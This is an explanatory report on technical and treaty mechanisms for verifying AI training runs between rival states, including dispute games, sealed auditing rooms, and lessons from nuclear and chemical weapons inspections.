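Paid auditors have a reason to skip the work. If provers never cheat, every check ends in a pass, and an auditor can save money by reporting a pass without looking. If auditors do that, cheating becomes safe. Computer scientists call this the verifier's dilemma. *opML* (2024), a system for checking AI results on a blockchain, calculates where it leads when both sides act only on their own interests. The prover cheats with probability

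C ÷ (R + L)

where C is the cost of a check, R the reward for catching a cheat and L the verifier's own loss from missing one. Suppose a check costs $1 million. An auditor who earns $5 million for catching a cheat and loses nothing by missing one will face cheating 20% of the time. A rival state might get no reward for catching a cheat but suffer the equivalent of $1 billion in harm from missing one. It would face cheating only 0.1% of the time, because the prover knows that the state has every reason to look.

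With several potential verifiers, though, each may leave the work to the others. An agreement could assign segments to particular states, but its members would still need to know that those states had done the reruns. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that a fixed scale of rewards can't make checking worthwhile if cheating is rare enough and the verifier reports only "success" or "fail". One way around this is to give the verifier the opening checkpoint and the data, but withhold the closing hash until it submits its own. It couldn't produce the right hash without doing the work, unless the prover or another verifier shared it. *It Takes Two* (2024) instead bases payments on a comparison of several verifiers' reports.

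The rivalry that motivates a state to check claims could also lead it to report a mismatch it never found, to embarrass the other side or justify breaking the agreement. If both sides can reproduce the computation bit for bit, a dispute game would clear an honest prover. Some protocols for covert adversaries also offer what *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) describes as public verifiability. This means that an honest party that detects cheating can produce a certificate that proves the cheating to outsiders without revealing any honest party's private data. Outsiders could then easily ignore an accuser who has no certificate.

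False accusations are a bigger problem when the check has a tolerance. When Su and colleagues reused their limits for different data, machines and settings, they wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest segments on average and 1.1% in the worst case. If errors are independent, an honest prover would fail at least once in 300 draws about 15% of the time at the average rate and 96% of the time at the worst rate. A hostile verifier could then cite a genuine mismatch.

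Even a failed challenge can do some harm, because the prover has to take machines off other work to answer it. In the Llama example, the machines would be diverted for about 16 hours in a dispute over the complete run, but for only ten minutes in a dispute over one 100-step segment. An agreement could limit the number of full challenges and make the loser pay.

Both sides might also prefer weak checks. Two governments that each want to keep a secret project could accept each other's records without looking closely and tell the public that the agreement was working. Recent experiments do not address this problem. Nguyen and colleagues leave dishonest verifiers to future work, Xia and colleagues exclude collusion between provider and auditor, and Su and colleagues assume that most of their committee is honest.

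The best protection is probably to let more parties check. Complete reruns require every additional verifier to have enough chips to repeat the whole run, but with sampling, a third state with a thousand H100s could draw its own random sample of 300 segments from the Llama run and rerun them in about a month. The two governments would have to admit that state to the agreement, and they have little reason to if they are colluding. A later government could also reopen the records, since the original hashes would show whether anyone had altered them. But the state with the most to hide would have to keep the checkpoints until then, which come to 49 petabytes in this example.

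## Keeping weights, data and methods secret during a rerun

Each additional party that reruns training needs access to the prover's secrets and may be a rival state. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would show one side that the other is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure.

Verifying a training run conflicts with keeping it secret. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a monitor checking whether a run stayed under a compute threshold might also learn how quickly a state can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are, and which data centres do national-security work. A full rerun exposes even more, because whoever performs it ends up with a copy of the model.

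### What each stage of a dispute exposes

In Verde, the model's graph, its starting weights and the training data belong to the customer, so Arun and colleagues assume that the referee already has them. Under an AI agreement, they would all belong to the prover, who would want to hide them from both the verifier and the referee.

In the Llama example, a dispute would expose the following:

| Stage | What it exposes | To whom |
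|---|---|---|
| The rerun before the dispute | Code, checkpoints, and training data or users' prompts | The verifier |
| Search for the training step | The number of steps and the hashes of some checkpoints | The referee |
| Search for the operator | The number of operators in a step and a hash for each | The referee |
| Opening the disputed operator | The type of operation, its connections, and hashes of its inputs and outputs | The referee |
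| Recalculating the whole operator | Its input arrays, such as a matrix of 872 million weights | The referee |
| Recalculating one number in the output | 16,384 weights and 16,384 numbers calculated from the training text | The referee |

If the search continues down to a single number, the referee needs to see only about one in 25 million of the model's weights. The prover could also keep most of the graph and data hidden by committing to them before the dispute. It would then reveal only the entry for the disputed operator and use a Merkle path to show that the entry belongs to the agreed graph. Verde doesn't need this variant, because its customer has nothing to hide from the referee.

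Hashes can also reveal secrets, because anyone who guesses a file's contents can hash the guess and compare it with the file's hash. A verifier with hashes of individual training documents could test whether a particular book was among them, and a short prompt would be even easier to guess. The prover can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each item before hashing it.

Limiting what the verifier sees is much harder, because the verifier has to do the rerun. Sampling reduces the data exposed, since rerunning 100 steps requires only the text for those steps. But every checkpoint contains all of the model's weights at that moment, so a single segment from late in the run reveals nearly the whole model. To rerun inference, the verifier needs the finished weights and the customers' prompts.

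The verifier may also want to hide its test questions from developers, who could otherwise train their models on them. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the tests in an enclave, a protected area inside a chip, which would hide the weights from the auditor and the questions from the developer. *Trusting What You Cannot See* uses an enclave to rerun blocks of training. Both designs require trust in the chip's maker, and rival states may not have that trust.

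### A sealed room in the prover's building

Another approach is to let the verifier's machine read the secrets but prevent it from passing them on. Scher and Thiergart propose a trusted data centre, which might have on-site staff with little outside contact, and estimate that it is one to six years away. Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, develops the idea in more detail, proposing an auditing environment, a sealed set of machines that checks secret records and releases only an agreed verdict.

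The auditing environment is inside the prover's data centre, so the secret records never leave the building, even in encrypted form. It contains at least three small clusters of machines: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts, and one that a third party trusts. The clusters come from different suppliers and run different software. Each has an air gap, meaning that it has no network connection except a few controlled links. The verifier already has hashes of the data centre's traffic from the network taps. An audit then has six steps:

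1. The verifier chooses some of the hashes and sends them in over a one-way optical link. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has a receiver but no laser. The prover watches the fibre for any signal travelling the wrong way.
2. The prover supplies the records behind those hashes, a description of what they are, and the details needed to reproduce the rounding, such as the batch size. Optical splitters give every cluster the same input. The simplest kind of splitter is just fused glass fibres, which either side can inspect under a microscope.
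3. Each cluster checks that the records match the hashes and then reruns the work.
4. Each cluster checks whether the work followed the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
5. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room.
6. If they agree, the verdict goes out through a device that the prover controls. This device reads the message and sends it again with a new signal and new timing, which removes anything hidden in the original light pulses. Both sides receive the same message, and the verifier's cluster gets a copy so that it can check for changes.

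If the audit finds nothing wrong, the message may contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about. If it finds a violation, the message can point to the hashes of the suspicious records.

Each side relies on its own cluster, so neither has to trust chips supplied by the other. The prover's cluster would block any message containing more than the agreed verdict, and the verifier's would block a false "pass" verdict.

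A prover who can't produce a record that matches its hash fails the audit. If the rerun gives a different result from the one declared, or the clusters produce different results, the two sides have to investigate, but Cankaya leaves the details for later. In a dispute game, the clusters could compare hashes inside the room until they had narrowed the disagreement to one calculation, then release only the roughly 33,000 numbers a referee would need. This would work for a disagreement about arithmetic, but not for one about whether a user's request broke the rules.

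Cankaya suggests that the whole environment might fit in three server racks. That may be enough for checking inference, but repeating large training runs takes more machines. A rack of 72 H100s would take about 37 hours to repeat 100 steps of the Llama run, so a sample of 300 such segments would take 15 months. Finishing in about a month would require 1,024 H100s in each cluster. The sealed room would then hold more than 3,000 chips and be much harder to guard.

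### Fast chips that nobody has to trust

Even a state that chooses its own machines can't be sure they are secure, because AI chips and their software are very complex and few states make their own chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a survey of ways to check chips during design and manufacture. The survey found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

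Cankaya therefore divides each cluster into an "instructor" and an "executor". The instructor is a small device that does only simple tasks, such as comparing bits, so its owner can check its logic thoroughly. The executor is an ordinary AI chip that does the heavy computing.

The instructor gives the executor the inputs to a calculation but not the prover's claimed result, so a compromised executor can't simply copy it. The instructor then compares the executor's result with the prover's. The instructor can also check that both sides have signed a program before the executor runs it. This prevents the verifier from adding a program that searches the records for unrelated secrets.

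Dividing the work this way also makes it easier to get identical results. The clusters should differ as much as possible so that they don't share a hidden flaw, but they all have to reproduce the prover's rounding exactly. If nobody has to trust the executors, all three clusters can use the same type of chip as the prover and differ in their instructors. But an accidental fault in that type of chip could then affect all the reruns in the same way. Emulators on different processors would avoid this, but they are much slower.

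### What leaks when a check fails

When the clusters disagree, no verdict leaves the room, and the verifier can see that it is missing. A dishonest verifier could use missing verdicts as a signal, with a cluster rigged to make some audits fail. Cankaya counts each failure as a one-bit leak.

At a thousand bits a day, nobody could steal a large model. The weights of the Llama model, at two bytes each, come to 6.5 × 10^12 bits, which would take nearly 18 million years to leak. But some valuable secrets are short. An encryption key may have only 256 bits, and a single bit is enough to reveal whether a model has a military version.

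Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance how many failures to accept before they investigate. The limit can't be zero, because honest machines sometimes fail. It should also account for the information that can be conveyed by which audits fail. Allowing up to five failures in 1,000 audits permits about 8 trillion patterns of failure, enough to convey 43 bits.

Even audits that a laboratory passes can leak information. If an audit checks only whether a rerun matches, an honest prover always passes, so the verifier learns nothing else. Programs that screen records are riskier because their results depend on what the records contain. Daley warns that even a series of narrow results might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, particularly if the verifier combines them with satellite images and data on hiring and power use. The verifier could also store the results and analyse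 them years later with better AI. Auditing on a fixed timetable would hide some of these patterns.

*Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) proposes measuring such leaks in nuclear inspections by how much an inspector learns beyond what they already knew. Daley reports that researchers have recently measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but not in a complete system facing a hostile state.

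### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors have had a similar problem for decades. They want to confirm that a container holds a real warhead before they give a state credit for dismantling it. The warhead's radiation could show this, but would also reveal secrets about its design. An information barrier is a device that measures the radiation but displays only a pass or a fail.

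Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States developed one of the earliest, called CIVET, around 1990. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a custom-built circuit board with no operating system and no memory except four removable cards. The monitoring side supplied one card, which held a check code for every word of the agreed program, and the processor stopped if a word didn't match its code. Both sides could also compile the program separately and compare the results byte by byte. To check the chips, they could pick some at random from a large batch and take them apart. According to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*, US government exercises used CIVET to verify warheads and their components.

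Sandia National Laboratories later developed TRIS, which compared an object's radiation with a stored measurement from a trusted reference warhead. One computer processed the secret data, and a separate one communicated with the user.

CIVET and TRIS showed that a machine could make the measurement and reduce it to a simple answer. But Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, found that almost thirty years of research had not produced a system that satisfied both sides at once. The host must be confident that the device can't leak secrets, and the inspector that it can't report a false pass. The inspector may need to examine the device after the measurement to be confident of this, but by then it has handled the host's secrets.

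Neither side can easily prove that a device has no hidden functions. When Russian experts studied CIVET's design with Brookhaven, they listed many places to hide a transmitter, a battery or extra memory, including inside parts that looked like ordinary capacitors. Later systems were often more complex than CIVET, and one ran Windows XP. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chips in an information barrier probably contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to show.

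Kütt and Glaser went back to simpler electronics, building a barrier using an Apple IIe, a home computer whose 1970s processor has only about 4,200 transistors. It is unlikely that anyone at the time planted a flaw in the processor to defeat warhead inspections decades later. The device could detect small differences between radiation sources in two to three minutes.

Kowitt and colleagues built their barrier without digital processors. It has about 500 parts, such as resistors and transistors, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal. In tests, it distinguished highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine warhead, from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The team has not yet developed a procedure for certifying the parts, or dealt with possible tampering in the detector, cables and power supply.

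A dispute game could leave the referee with a task small enough for a simple device that both sides can inspect. The last calculation in the game takes only about 33,000 operations. Even at 10,000 cycles per operation, the Apple's processor, which runs at a million cycles a second, would finish in under six minutes, plus the time needed to check the hashes. The reruns that lead up to that calculation would still need fast chips in a sealed room. A 100-step segment of the Llama run takes 3.8 × 10^21 operations, which would take the Apple more than 100 million years even at one operation per cycle.

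A newer design from Sandia divides responsibility similarly to Cankaya's. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes this design, in which the host supplies the hardware that handles secret data and the inspecting side supplies the program that runs on it. Each side also has its own unit for communicating with the protected part.

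Nuclear arms treaties have mostly avoided the problem of verifying something while keeping it secret. Kowitt and colleagues explain that US agreements with the Soviet Union and Russia focused on dismantling missiles and bombers, partly because verifying warheads without revealing their designs was so hard. The equivalent for AI would be to count and limit chips without inspecting what they run, but this would not verify any claim about a particular model.

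*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues more optimistically that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those arms control has managed. But that preparation includes developing private, secure and affordable ways to check hardware, the problem that the designers of nuclear barriers have struggled with.

### Objections to exposing the weights

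A verifier can deter cheating by catching it some of the time, but the prover can't protect its weights that way, because a single theft may be enough and can't be undone. Cankaya therefore sets a much stricter standard for the auditing environment than for the rest of the data centre, with practically no tolerance for leaks to the verifier.

One protection is to limit how much data can leave the room. At 1,000 bits a second, the Llama weights would take about 205 years to get out, but a one-page description of a new training method could leave in less than half a minute. To protect short secrets like this, the prover has to rely on its own cluster to check every message before it leaves.

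Giving each data centre its own auditing environment would keep the records on site, but it would also create more places where a leak could occur. A few shared environments would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to send its secrets to them. Cankaya leaves this choice open.

A hostile state might bribe or threaten the people who install, repair and guard the machines. Cankaya suggests using cameras, sensors and mixed teams whose members watch one another. The Russian experts who studied CIVET recommended special clothing and metal detectors for both sides' staff, and inspections of their glasses, jewellery and hearing aids. Arms-control treaties have similar procedures, known as managed access, to protect secrets during visits. Automated audits would involve fewer people, but somebody would still have to replace broken parts.

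*Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) warns that information barriers and tamper-indicating seals are particularly likely to become "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. To address this, Cankaya would have experts attack the design on paper and then in the laboratory.

In the comments on Cankaya's draft, some readers objected that AI programs screening the records would raise many false alarms, and that a cheater could hide a violation among them. The draft lists how to tell a violation from a technical fault as an open problem. The objection is weaker for exact reruns, because the two sides can trace a mismatch to a particular calculation, though they would still have to decide whether a hardware error had caused it.

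### Which parts exist

Cankaya expects most of the system could use off-the-shelf parts, including the optical splitters and one-way links. Railways, aircraft and spacecraft already use redundant computers that must agree before they act, although mainly to protect against faults rather than attacks.

TrustGuard's "sentry" is probably the closest existing device to the instructor. It repeats some of a larger processor's calculations and holds back the output until it has checked them. Its designers tested it in simulation and built a prototype on a reprogrammable chip, using only 3,543 lines of hardware code. Unlike Cankaya's proposal, TrustGuard assumes that everyone trusts a single checking device.

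Researchers have also built prototypes for rerunning inference. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, mentions one that deals with nondeterminism. The report describes checks on training as future research and notes that many of the methods discussed there are not ready for large-scale use.

Nobody appears to have built the complete auditing environment. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed small, mutually secured clusters among the infrastructure that verification would need. Cankaya's open questions include how to securely install and power each side's machines. Two companies could run a first test without a treaty by putting an openly published model in such an environment, planting secrets in its records and inviting outside experts to try to extract them.

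## Challenge inspections in arms control

An AI agreement would need rules for cases where one state suspects another of cheating. The closest precedent is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit that one party to a treaty can demand at a site it suspects. Negotiators have had to decide who may demand such a visit, who may block it, and what the host may hide from the inspectors. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to make the same decisions for disputes over training runs.

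### How a challenge works under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans its members from making, storing or using chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit sites that members have declared. They can also carry out challenge inspections anywhere, including at undeclared sites. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes these inspections as a "safety net" beneath the routine visits.

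Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets the basic rules for challenge inspections. Any member may demand an inspection of any place under another member's control. Members should first try to settle their doubts by asking the other state for an explanation, which it must give within ten days, but they may skip this step. The demand must include the reasons for the suspicion and goes to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-state Executive Council. The Director-General must notify the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.

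The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, must agree that the demand is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The inspection goes ahead if 11 members fail to oppose it, and as Tucker points out, members who stay away count in effect as supporters of the inspection.

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, sets the timetable for these inspections. The host country gets 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It can dispute the boundary of the site, but must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival, so it has up to five days to prepare. Once the inspectors reach the boundary, they can monitor the exits and take soil and air samples outside. After they enter, they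 have 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more.

Inside the site, the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see. The rules, known as managed access, let the host protect secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit a chemical test to whether certain substances are present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of entering them all. It must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. British officials who had practised such inspections at their own government sites concluded that no building was too sensitive to allow some form of access.

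The team may not include nationals of either the accusing or the accused state, though the accuser can send an observer if the host agrees. The inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. In the final report, which can take about seven more weeks, they give the facts they found and assess how well the host cooperated. The Council then considers whether anyone broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to an inspection. If it finds abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs.

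### A treaty that requires a vote to begin

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) reverses the voting rule. Any member state may ask for an inspection to find out whether a nuclear explosion took place, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve it.

| | Chemical weapons treaty | Test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council vote | 31 of 41 can stop an inspection | 30 of 51 must approve an inspection |
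| Time for the vote | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Arrival of inspectors | At least 12 hours after notice | Within six days of the request |
| Maximum length | 84 hours | 60 days, plus an extension of up to 70 |

The difference matters most when many governments abstain. If 20 members of each council voted for an inspection and the rest abstained, the chemical inspection would go ahead and the nuclear one would not. A state asking for a nuclear inspection also needs technical evidence, from either the treaty's worldwide network of sensors or the state's own satellites and instruments. Once a nuclear inspection has begun, a progress report is due within 25 days, after which the inspection continues unless a majority of the Council votes to stop it.

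Nobody has tested the test ban treaty's inspection procedure in a real dispute, because the treaty has never entered into force. An AI agreement would also have to decide whether visits to suspected secret data centres go ahead unless members vote to block them, or only if members vote to approve them. Governments worried about espionage would probably prefer the test ban's rule, which requires approval and so makes inspections much easier to block.

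### Why no state has demanded a chemical inspection

No state has demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in more than 29 years. Greengarden (2020) described such a demand as "uncharted territory" in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

One explanation is that the threat of inspection deters violations. In January 2002, John Bolton, then the US official responsible for arms control, called challenge inspections "a deterrent to would-be violators" as well as a way of finding facts. A government planning a secret weapons plant has to consider that inspectors could arrive within days. States seem to take this possibility seriously. According to Tucker, at least eight countries, including India, Pakistan and the United States, had held practice inspections by 2002. The OPCW still reports to its members on whether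 it is ready to carry out a real one, most recently in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). But it is hard to show that the threat has deterred anyone, because that requires evidence that a government would otherwise have built a weapons plant.

The other explanation is that the drawbacks of demanding an inspection are too great for the accuser. Tucker writes that governments are influenced by politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and the fear that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. Experts at Tucker's workshop had only 84 hours to work with in their fictional case, and Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find a "smoking gun" such as filled munitions. An inspection that found nothing could embarrass the accuser and make a guilty state look innocent.

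The strongest evidence for this second explanation is that governments have made public accusations without demanding inspections. By 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States of violating it at Guantanamo Bay. Ukraine has reported more than 10,000 breaches since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. If these governments believed their accusations, deterrence had already failed, yet they chose not to request a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest tool.

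Sudan is the latest example. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the US announced in spring 2025 that Sudan had used chemical weapons in 2024, and then imposed sanctions. Sudan set up its own committee, whose interim report in July 2026 found no evidence to support the accusation. The US ambassador replied that a domestic inquiry was no substitute for independent verification. Human Rights Watch had called for a challenge inspection in October 2025 (*Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas*). The OPCW told The National that several countries had formally asked Sudan for an explanation by September 2026 (*Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry*, 2026). At the end of November, the Executive Council, on which Sudan had a seat, was still examining the allegations (Matiashe, 2026, *Diplomatic Setback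 at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical*).

The OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation themselves, as its head reminded members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). The organisation was also missing a quarter of its annual €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share, according to Deutsch (2026) in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*.

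Governments may have had reasons other than political repercussions for not demanding inspections. Sudan is in a civil war, which would make any inspection dangerous. Governments have also had other ways to get evidence. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, notes that OPCW investigations proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. After a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to check its findings from samples taken in England, which didn't require access to Russia. Together, these cases suggest that political repercussions explain the lack of demands better than deterrence does. The right to demand an inspection may still discourage some states from building large secret stockpiles.

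### North Korea's refusal in 1993

The International Atomic Energy Agency can ask for a similar visit, called a special inspection. It asked North Korea for one in 1993 after a measurement did not match the country's declaration. A dispute over a training run would begin in much the same way.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. The International Atomic Energy Agency analysed samples from the plant at Yongbyon and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions. US satellite photographs showed two nearby sites that looked like stores for nuclear waste, and samples from them might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated.

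On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, requested access to both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board reported the case to the UN Security Council on 1 April. In May the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea reached a deal that froze the work at Yongbyon but postponed the full accounting for years. The deal collapsed in 2002, before the agency had inspected the two sites. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

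The measurements had shown that the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium was missing. Similarly, after a failed rerun, a verifier would need further access to find out what the chips had actually done.

### Inspections that need no accusation

The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other a yearly quota of inspections. The inspecting side could choose any eligible site without giving a reason, so it did not have to accuse the other side of a violation.

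The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15, and finally 10. Inspectors gave at least 16 hours' notice of their arrival and named the site only after they had landed. The host then had nine hours to take them there. The START treaties on long-range weapons continued the practice. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The United States and Russia carried out 328 before the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020.

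New START's quotas made inspections routine, but this arrangement ended when relations broke down over Ukraine. Russia refused to let inspections resume in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026.

These inspections also covered only listed sites. During the INF talks, the United States first asked for the right to visit suspicious sites anywhere, but backed away in 1987, when it seemed that the Soviet Union might accept and demand the same access to sensitive American sites. The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, it had no right under the treaty to demand an inspection. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 with the dispute unresolved.

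### Three inspections or seven

Under a quota, the parties must agree on how many inspections are enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the treaty needed some inspections. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three a year, while the United States asked for seven.

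They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections. Both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

Daley argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The difference between them might have mattered little by itself. If seismometers had recorded 70 suspicious tremors in a year and one was a secret test, three inspections chosen at random would have had a 4% chance of finding it, and seven would have had a 10% chance. Good intelligence about where to look could have improved either side's odds.

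Domestic politics made it harder to agree on how much verification was enough. A country could muffle an underground explosion, but nobody knew how well this would work in practice. Opponents of a test ban stressed the most worrying assumptions, while supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and the risk of getting caught. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, with opponents treating every imaginable way to cheat as proof that an agreement is unverifiable.

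A quota of reruns might be easier to negotiate, because each extra check takes machine time rather than another visit by foreign inspectors. In the Llama example, if 1% of the segments were false, rerunning 700 segments instead of 300 would raise the chance of detection from 95% to 99.9%, and would keep 1,024 H100s busy for 75 days instead of 32. The two sides could also change the number each year. But they would still have to agree on the smallest violation the checks should be able to catch, and more checks would mean more chances for secrets to leak.

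### Measuring each other's explosions

A later dispute over nuclear testing ended more successfully. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The United States had still not ratified the treaty when, in the 1980s, it accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. The evidence came from distant seismometers, and scientists disagreed about how to convert the readings into yields, because the same explosion produces different signals in different kinds of rock.

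In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The scientists lowered a cable into the ground near the explosive. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the size of the explosion. They also compared the results with seismic readings. In June 1990 the two countries signed new verification rules that used both methods, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took effect that December.

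The experiment gave both sides experience with the same instruments and explosions of roughly known size, so they could argue about later readings on a common basis. It didn't require either side to admit to a violation.

States could try something similar with AI before signing an agreement. Each could train a small, harmless model on its own chips and let the other rerun the training. This would show how often honest results disagree, especially between different makers' chips, and how many of those disagreements come from hardware errors. They could also plant a few false segments to see whether the reruns caught them. Daley recommends such joint tests before negotiating positions harden, covering what a system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also discusses how the two countries could develop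 verification methods that both would trust. Speed would matter, since scientists spent two decades preparing the test ban's monitoring system.

### How a digital challenge would differ

Most checks on declared training would not require an accusation. A public source of random numbers could choose segments every day, so a prover would have no reason to take offence when one of its segments was chosen. This resembles the INF and START inspection quotas more than a challenge under Article IX. Inspectors could also do far more digital checks than physical ones. Tucker reports that chemical inspectors could realistically collect and analyse about seven samples during an 84-hour visit. A rerun could cover hundreds of segments. Regular checks would also give both sides practice, whereas chemical inspectors have practised challenge inspections only in exercises.

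But random checks have the same weakness as the INF quotas, because they apply only to what the prover has declared. A state that wanted to investigate a suspected secret data centre would still have to name the site and accept the political consequences that have discouraged challenges under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Inspectors who reached such a site might find little evidence of what its computers had done. Chemical weapons can leave residues in soil or on equipment, and a nuclear explosion leaves radioactive material underground. But a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that hasn't, and the operator can delete the files. A rerun can test only a computation that somebody recorded, so the verifier needs hashes, data from network taps or power readings collected before the suspicion arose.

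An agreement could avoid part of this problem by requiring states to register every large cluster of AI chips. An unregistered cluster would then be a violation whatever it had been running, and inspectors could establish that by seeing the chips. The host could cover its screens and log off its computers without hiding the chips, so managed access in its existing form would work well enough.

Covering secrets during an inspection would work much less well for checking a particular model. At a chemical plant, the host can often cover a secret process and still show that a tank contains no nerve agent. In a training rerun, the weights and data that need to be kept secret are also the evidence. Covering them would prevent the check, which is why proposals for AI rely on sealed machines. The OPCW's experience offers little guidance here because, at the time of Tucker's workshop, the organization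 didn't recruit experts in forensic computing.

Delay matters less for digital records than for chemical traces. A host with five days' warning might remove evidence from a plant, but a prover can't secretly alter a training record once the verifier has its hashes.

An inspection could also finish while a large training run is still under way. Even if the host used every hour the chemical treaty allows, the inspection would end eight and a half days after the notice, while the Llama run took about 67 days. Daley cautions that discovering a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no advance warning. The chemical inspectors' final report could arrive seven weeks later, which might be too late.

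The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps the accuser's nationals off the inspection team because the report depends on the inspectors' honesty. In a dispute game, the accuser itself can rerun the computation, because the referee checks the calculation left in dispute. That check does not protect an honest prover from a false claim that it has a secret site.

Neither kind of challenge can force a state to cooperate. But daily checks would reveal a refusal within a day, before any government had to decide whether to accuse the state.

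## Who would referee a dispute between rival states

In a dispute over a training run, cryptographers ask the referee to decide only whose number is wrong in the last calculation. States, however, would argue mostly about why it is wrong and whether the error breaches the agreement.

Almost anyone can answer the first question, since the last calculation in the Llama example takes about 33,000 operations. The parties just have to agree beforehand on the rounding rules and the hashes that fix the inputs.

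The second question needs judgement. Suppose the calculation shows that the prover's record contains a wrong number at step 700,000. The prover blames a faulty chip, and the verifier suspects undeclared training data. Repeating the arithmetic won't show which explanation is right. Daley makes a similar point about zero-knowledge proofs, which can limit what the parties reveal but can't determine who should judge ambiguous evidence.

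One draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), names no judge and leaves the parties to consult and negotiate. States that wanted a judge would have at least five options.

### A joint commission

The two parties could judge the case together. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss compliance with their first strategic arms agreements (SALT), including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The commission could consider compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous" (treaty text, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). It had no neutral members and, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), no power to impose sanctions. Either side could block a finding by refusing to agree.

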